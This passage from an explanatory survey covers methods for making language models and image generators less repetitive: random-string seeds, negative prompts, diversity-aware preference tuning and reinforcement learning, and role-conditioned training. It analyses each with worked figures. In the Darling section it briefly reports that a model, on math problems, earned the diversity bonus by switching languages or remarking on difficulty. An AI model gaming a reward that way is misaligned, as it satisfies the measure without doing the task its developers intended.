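A softer version multiplies each set's stated probability by exp(−λs), where s is the total score of its names and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.25, and another has a stated probability of 0.4 and a score of 0.01. With λ = 10, the second set is chosen 88 percent of the time, even though the model rated it less fitting.

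The placeholders and verbalized sampling together reduced concentration by 89 percent, and adding the strict count raised the reduction to 95 percent. Without the count, the model has no record of its earlier stories and can keep using the same name. In one such run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara remained the most common name throughout. With the count, Elara soon disappeared, though a new name, Kaelen, rose to between 4 and 6 percent.

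Part of the strict version's lead comes from its many full names, because Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different in the table. When only first names are compared, the strict version's chance of a match is 1.0 percent, nearly the same as the reviewer's 1.1 percent. Speculative naming also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

The benefit to readers is less clear. Three people, including one of the researchers, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the strict version's names in six of the eight comparisons that had a winner, but found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Either result could easily be chance. New names don't change the plot, and when the researchers left out the five pictures, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called.

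### Starting from a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. One way to do this is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and take the remainder. The codes for "k7Qz" are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. With three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the remainder is 2, so the model picks option 2.

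The method works even if each character is somewhat predictable. Suppose a model is choosing between heads and tails, and each character has a 70 percent chance of an even code. If the characters are independent, the sum of ten codes is even 50.005 percent of the time, because the biases largely cancel. A second proof by Misaki and Akiba allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, provided that no character becomes too predictable. If the model wrote the same string every time, it would also make the same choice every time.

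Misaki and Akiba tested five models on choices with specified probabilities, such as a fair coin or nine options with unequal odds. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the requested and actual frequencies, which is zero when the two match. The string reduced this divergence by 51 to 99 percent in 24 of 25 combinations of model and task. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the divergence on a fair coin fell from 0.036 to 0.003. The exception was QwQ-32B on a fair coin, which was already close to even without the string.

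RandomBench switched off written reasoning, which ruled out this kind of procedure. The string removes the need to keep a record of earlier answers, and users can apply it to models that don't let them change the temperature.

Misaki and Akiba report that having a model use a random string to choose among its ideas produces more varied responses to open-ended requests than raising the temperature or rewording the prompt, with no loss of quality. But the choice is limited to ideas the model comes up with. If it uses the string to choose from five names, and the five are always Elara, Elias, Lyra, Kaelen and Leo, even a perfectly random choice produces only those five.

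### Why naming an unwanted object can produce it

Using a prompt to keep an object out of a picture is also hard with image generators. If the network has learned to respond to "bottle" but not to "without", the prompt "a table without a bottle" makes a bottle more likely.

A negative prompt is a separate text field for unwanted things. In diffusion models with classifier-free guidance, it replaces the estimate without a prompt:

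guided estimate = estimate with negative prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate with negative prompt)

When s is above 1, each denoising step moves away from what the negative prompt describes. Putting "bottle" in the negative prompt therefore steers the image away from bottles, without the model having to process the word "without". This adds little computation because guidance already requires two estimates per step. But some fast generators are trained to reproduce the effect of guidance with a single estimate, so the software has no second estimate to replace.

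Like guidance in general, a negative prompt can't create a link between words and images that the model hasn't learned, but it can have a large effect where the link exists. In approximate Bayesian terms, it divides a picture's probability by p(negative prompt | picture)^(s − 1). If the prompt "10:10" is twice as probable given a watch showing 10:10 as given a watch showing another time, then at s = 7.5 the negative prompt makes that pose about 90 times less likely relative to the others. Even when this works, the next most common pose may take over, much as Hemlock took over from Tiber, because a negative prompt specifies only what the picture should not show.

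### Adding variety during denoising

Other methods make a set of pictures more varied without naming anything to avoid. One is to use weaker guidance in the early steps. Another, condition-annealed sampling, adds random noise to the prompt's embedding at the start and gradually removes it, so each picture starts from a slightly different version of the prompt. With too much noise, pictures can miss details of the prompt, especially those set in the early steps, such as the position of objects.

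Particle guidance generates several pictures together. At each step, the software measures how similar the unfinished pictures are and adjusts them to be less alike. This takes extra computation and memory, and too strong an adjustment can produce pictures that differ mainly in their flaws. The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it compares whole pictures of watches, it may vary the straps and backgrounds but leave the hands at 10:10 in every picture.

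These methods are better suited to filling gaps than to correcting overrides. If a sampler spread the hands evenly over all 720 possible times, it would remove the default for "a watch", but a request for 2:35 would succeed only about 1.5 percent of the time by Cazzaniga's standard, which allows an error of five minutes. Generating many pictures and keeping a correct one can work only if the model sometimes gets the time right. With a success rate of 10 percent, a user needs 22 pictures for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct result.

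When a text prompt has too little influence on the image, adding a drawing can work better than words alone. In Cazzaniga's tests, adding a drawing of the requested dials roughly doubled the share of fully correct pictures. The user has to know what the result should look like, so this method is useful for correcting the time on a watch but of little use to someone who wants to be surprised.

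## Training methods that preserve or restore variety

Developers who can retrain a model have more options than users do. They can change the examples it learns from, the labels on those examples, or the rule for which answers to reinforce. They can also teach the model to vary its answers in response to a special input. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on small open models.

### Matching the variety of a target population

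SFT on narrow examples narrows a model's outputs, so an obvious remedy is to use more varied examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests whether training on enough answers from a group of people can make a model's answers as varied as the group's.

The paper measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If the possible answers have probabilities p_i, this is Σ p_i². The collision ratio is

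R = collision probability of the model / collision probability of the target

At R = 1 the model is as varied as the target, and at R = 2 it has half as many effective choices. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, R is 0.82/0.50, or 1.64. The ratio doesn't measure whether the answers are right, since a model that reversed a 70–30 split would still have an R of 1.

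A model fitted to limited data can miss in either direction. To explain why, the paper considers fitting the same model many times, each time to a new sample. If b_i is the average error in the probability of answer i, then

average R = 1 + (variance + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i) / Σ p_i²

The variance and the squared errors are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. Suppose the true split is 50–50, but small samples lead half of the fitted models to 70–30 and the other half to 30–70. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, so R is 1.16. The last term can be negative. For example, if the true split is 80–20 and a model that began with an even split has only reached 60–40, R is 0.52/0.68, or 0.76. That model is too varied because it hasn't yet learned how strongly people prefer the first answer.

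The researchers checked this on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. For the first language, the models started from random weights. They were too varied after training on the smallest datasets and too repetitive after training on most of the larger ones. For the second language, the models had already learned to favor a few common tokens. This initial preference accounted for at most 31 percent of the excess repetition, and the variance and squared errors accounted for the rest.

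The researchers then fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved toward the human level.

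Survey questions have a short list of possible answers and thousands of respondents. For jokes or stories, a developer would have to decide whose variety to match and then collect enough of their work. Training on varied data also doesn't guarantee equally varied output. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found less variety in models' outputs than in their training data for three families of language models and several image generators. The two papers are compatible because the theory predicts that variety will match only when a model fits its target closely.

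### Do pictures of empty shelves help with other objects?

For image generators, the equivalent is to add pictures of things they rarely get right. Chen and colleagues did this with empty objects, which substantially improved five generators on similar requests. They also tested whether the improvement in Stable Diffusion 1.5 carried over to other prompts:

| Prompts | Correct before | Correct after |
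|---|---|---|
| their 200 prompts about empty or absent objects | 38% | 54% |
| 100 kinds of object not in the training data | 13% | 20% |
| full objects, such as a tumbler full of water | 40% | 39% |

Some of the gain carried over to new objects, but the model still failed on four out of five of them. (The paper's introduction mentions a gain of 24.6 percent on unseen objects, but that figure matches the average improvement on the 200 prompts.) Training the model to draw empty things had almost no effect on how it drew full ones.

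Real photographs didn't work as a substitute for the generated pictures. Training on examples from a photo collection and a video collection lowered the score on the 200 prompts from 38 to 35 or 36 percent, apparently because few of the images clearly showed something empty. Without a step that rewrote captions, for example from "an empty table" to "a table without any bottles on it", the score reached only 42 percent. For clocks, new pictures had no effect until Güzelant and colleagues also changed how the model received the angles.

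The side effects were modest. The five generators' scores on a test of everyday knowledge changed by between −5 and +2 points, and 30 viewers liked the new pictures about as much as the old ones. Some pictures exaggerated the emptiness, which left the object itself malformed. All five generators date from 2024 or earlier. No comparable test seems to exist for full wine glasses.

### Labels that protect the choice of subject

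*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, from May 2026, separates what an answer is about from how well the model writes it. In the paper's notation, z is the subject of an answer y to a prompt x, and

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where R is the probability of choosing a subject, Q is the probability of writing a particular answer about it, and the sum runs over all subjects. Ordinary SFT changes both. Suppose a pretrained model sets 10 percent of its stories in villages, but 80 percent of the fine-tuning examples take place in one. Ordinary SFT pushes the model toward 80 percent. The new method aims to teach it to write better village stories while leaving the share of villages near 10 percent. (These percentages are invented.)

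It works in three steps:

1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags as well as the text.
2. In SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the training loss leaves them out. The model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning which tags the examples favor.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes tags, then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

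For stories beginning "Once upon a time", the researchers measured the entropy of eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name:

| Parameters | Base model | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method prevented about 85 percent of the loss in the largest model but 56 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model, so the headline result is not consistent across model sizes. In a separate test, the researchers restricted the SFT stories to as few as five topics. The ordinary model's stories narrowed along with the data, but the annotated model's narrowed much less.

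The two 2.5-billion-parameter models had almost the same average accuracy on nine standard tests, 62.3 percent with annotations and 62.4 percent without. But the annotated model did worse on seven of the nine, and a gain of eight points on a single test offset most of those losses. The larger drawback is that the tags have to be included from pretraining. When the researchers added them only during SFT, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT. The method therefore can't repair an existing model, and nobody appears to have tried it at the scale of a commercial one.

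### Preferring a rare good answer to a common poor one

Preference tuning normally compares the best answer with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loss function of DPO but chooses the pairs differently, so Song's survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), classifies the method (DivPO) as a way of selecting data.

For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. From the top group, DivPO takes the most unusual answer as the preferred one. From the bottom group, it takes the least unusual as the rejected one. "Unusual" can mean that the answer has a low probability under the model or contains rare words. Here is an invented example for a joke about coffee:

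| Answer | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the mugging joke | 10 | 50% |
| a pun on "grounds" | 9 | 3% |
| a pun on "latte" | 8 | 12% |
| a joke without a punch line | 5 | 5% |
| a plain fact about coffee | 2 | 20% |
| gibberish | 0 | 0.1% |

If each group covers 30 percent of the range, the top group contains the first three answers and the bottom group the last two. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the mugging joke to gibberish. This strengthens the default and teaches the model little, because it almost never writes gibberish. DivPO trains it to prefer the pun on "grounds" to the plain fact. Making each group cover more of the range increases variety but admits weaker answers.

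The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. In 10,000 tries, the number of different values was 8.5 percent of the number of valid answers after ordinary DPO and 54.1 percent after DivPO, averaged over the three attributes. Both versions generated new candidates throughout training. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points; the share of different values rose more than sixfold. All valid answers had the same reward in this test, so the method mainly taught the model to prefer rare people to common ones.

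In the story task, the model listed five keywords for a story title. DivPO's lists contained 74.6 percent more different words than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4 percent lower. But when the original Llama model turned the keywords into paragraphs, the advantage in different words shrank to about 15 percent. Counting different words also can't show whether the plots became more varied, since Olmo 3's stories grew more alike in meaning even as their wording diversified. Preparing the training data also takes a lot of computation. For the keyword task, the researchers generated and scored 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles.

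### Multiplying quality by difference

Reinforcement learning can include variety directly in the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their version Darling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgments decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and

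reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the three others, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a diversity of 1. With invented quality scores, the rewards are:

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bug" pun, first version | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
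| "bug" pun, second version | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| a different good joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a different bad joke | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Training now reinforces the different good joke most, although its quality score is slightly lower. The bad joke still scores below the average of 0.575, so training makes it less likely. Because the two scores are multiplied, a poor answer gets a low total even when it is different.

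Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference model's to give the win rate, and the last column shows the number of clearly different answers to a prompt:

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
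| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling improved both quality and variety, even in the 70-billion-parameter model. GRPO usually divides the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which turns tiny differences in score into large ones. Darling omits this step, which explains part of the improvement. With the step left in, its smaller model gave only 3.35 different answers.

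The results also depend on how difference is measured. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the model gave just 3.59 different answers. On math problems, it often earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

In one example from the Darling paper, a user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it names Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it adds a long justification each time, which may be a side effect of the training.

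### Giving the model a number to play

Darling and DivPO make a model more varied in every conversation, including those in which the user wants the single best answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA that lets the user switch variety on and off. During training, the instructions to the model include a line such as "You are role 3". The six roles have no descriptions. For each prompt, the model writes one answer in each role, and an answer earns a diversity bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five:

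bonus = smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

If five roles give the same answer and the sixth gives a different one, only the sixth gets a bonus. If the bonus were based on average distance, all six would get one.

A quality gate withholds the bonus from weak answers. The software scores five answers from the original model to the same prompt and sets the threshold at

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

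With scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer that scores 2.5 gets no bonus, however different it is. The threshold depends on the prompt, so the model doesn't lose the bonus just because a question is hard.

When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original Qwen3-8B and 16 when that model used a random string to choose. The broader results depend on whether the model reasons first:

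| Qwen3-8B | Mean embedding distance, open-ended queries | Quality on another set of open-ended prompts | Accuracy, seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reasoning, original | 0.13 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| no reasoning, MoDA | 0.48 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| reasoning, original | 0.14 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| reasoning, MoDA | 0.91 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

Without reasoning, MoDA appears to improve everything, but more than 80 percent of the gain in accuracy comes from two of the seven tests. The original model did unusually badly on those two, so training may have fixed a problem with how it answered them. With reasoning, the distance of 0.91 is suspiciously high. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical distance of about 0.89 between answers to entirely different queries, although the embedding models may not be comparable. Quality also fell from 4.90 to 3.39, which suggests that some answers differ because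 they are worse.

The paper reports tests with parts of the method removed. Assigning numbered roles to the original model did much less than training with them. Training on the diversity bonus alone gave the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were switched on. The researchers tried MoDA only on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

### A learned response to random noise

*PRISM* uses random numbers instead of roles. The researchers first collect many answers to each training prompt from several models. They then build a small set that covers as many different features as possible by repeatedly adding the answer with the most new ones. For stories, the features are clusters of similar embeddings.

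One method adds a little random noise during training to the embeddings of a few special tokens that mark the structure of the prompt, but doesn't change the prompt's words. It adds the same kind of noise when the trained model writes, in the hope that different noise will lead to different answers.

The theory behind this is weak. The software draws the noise independently of the example answer, so the noise can't help the model predict which answer comes next. Suppose two answers are equally common. A model that ignores the noise and gives each a probability of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to choose which answer to favor, giving that one 90 percent and the other 10, has an average loss of 1.20. Perfect training would therefore teach the model to ignore the noise. The researchers acknowledge that their objective allows this solution and that they observed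 the effect of the noise without deriving it.

The experiments do show a benefit. These are the results for short stories by Qwen2.5-7B, with the embedding distance multiplied by 100 and quality scored out of 100 by AI judges:

| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| selected answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
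| selected answers, noise only in training | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Selecting varied answers produced most of the added variety by itself. The noise mainly raised quality, which is odd because it was meant to select among equally good answers. Verbalized sampling gave slightly more variety without any training, but its stories were worse.

PRISM also increased the number of competition problems the model could solve in 64 tries, from 3 to 7 out of 30 on one test. It requires a large supply of alternative answers, which for stories came from eight other models. The right amount of noise depends on the task. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

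### Does removing one default weaken others?

Training on a broad range of prompts can help with tasks that weren't in the training data. Darling's training prompts didn't specifically target creative writing, yet the model's stories improved, and an AI judge found them more original. MoDA made scientific hypotheses much more varied, with a small loss in quality, but it hardly increased variety when the task was to propose a title and abstract for a future paper. Narrower training seems to carry over less well, as the empty objects showed.

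A model can also score higher on diversity and still keep its default. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained open models to write more varied teaching material, and SFT reduced the average similarity of their outputs by 20.6 percent. But 96 percent of the acceptable math problems still required students to compute or construct something, and the other seven types of task made up the remaining 4 percent. Gains in diversity also often came with less acceptable material.

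Nobody appears to have trained a language model to drop one specific default, such as the name Elias, and then measured whether an unrelated one, such as the joke it tells most often, also changed. The experiments on text also mostly measure variety when the prompt leaves a choice open, so they don't show whether a model gets better at following a request that goes against its default.

It is also unclear whether these methods would work on the leading commercial models, which outside researchers generally can't retrain. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, is the largest model in the training experiments described here. Cost is another obstacle, and *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to combine a model's weights from before and after alignment instead of training for diversity.

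New defaults can appear as old ones fade, as happened when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned names. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the original model is asked six times for a well-received book and gives *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles produce six different books, but four have "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).
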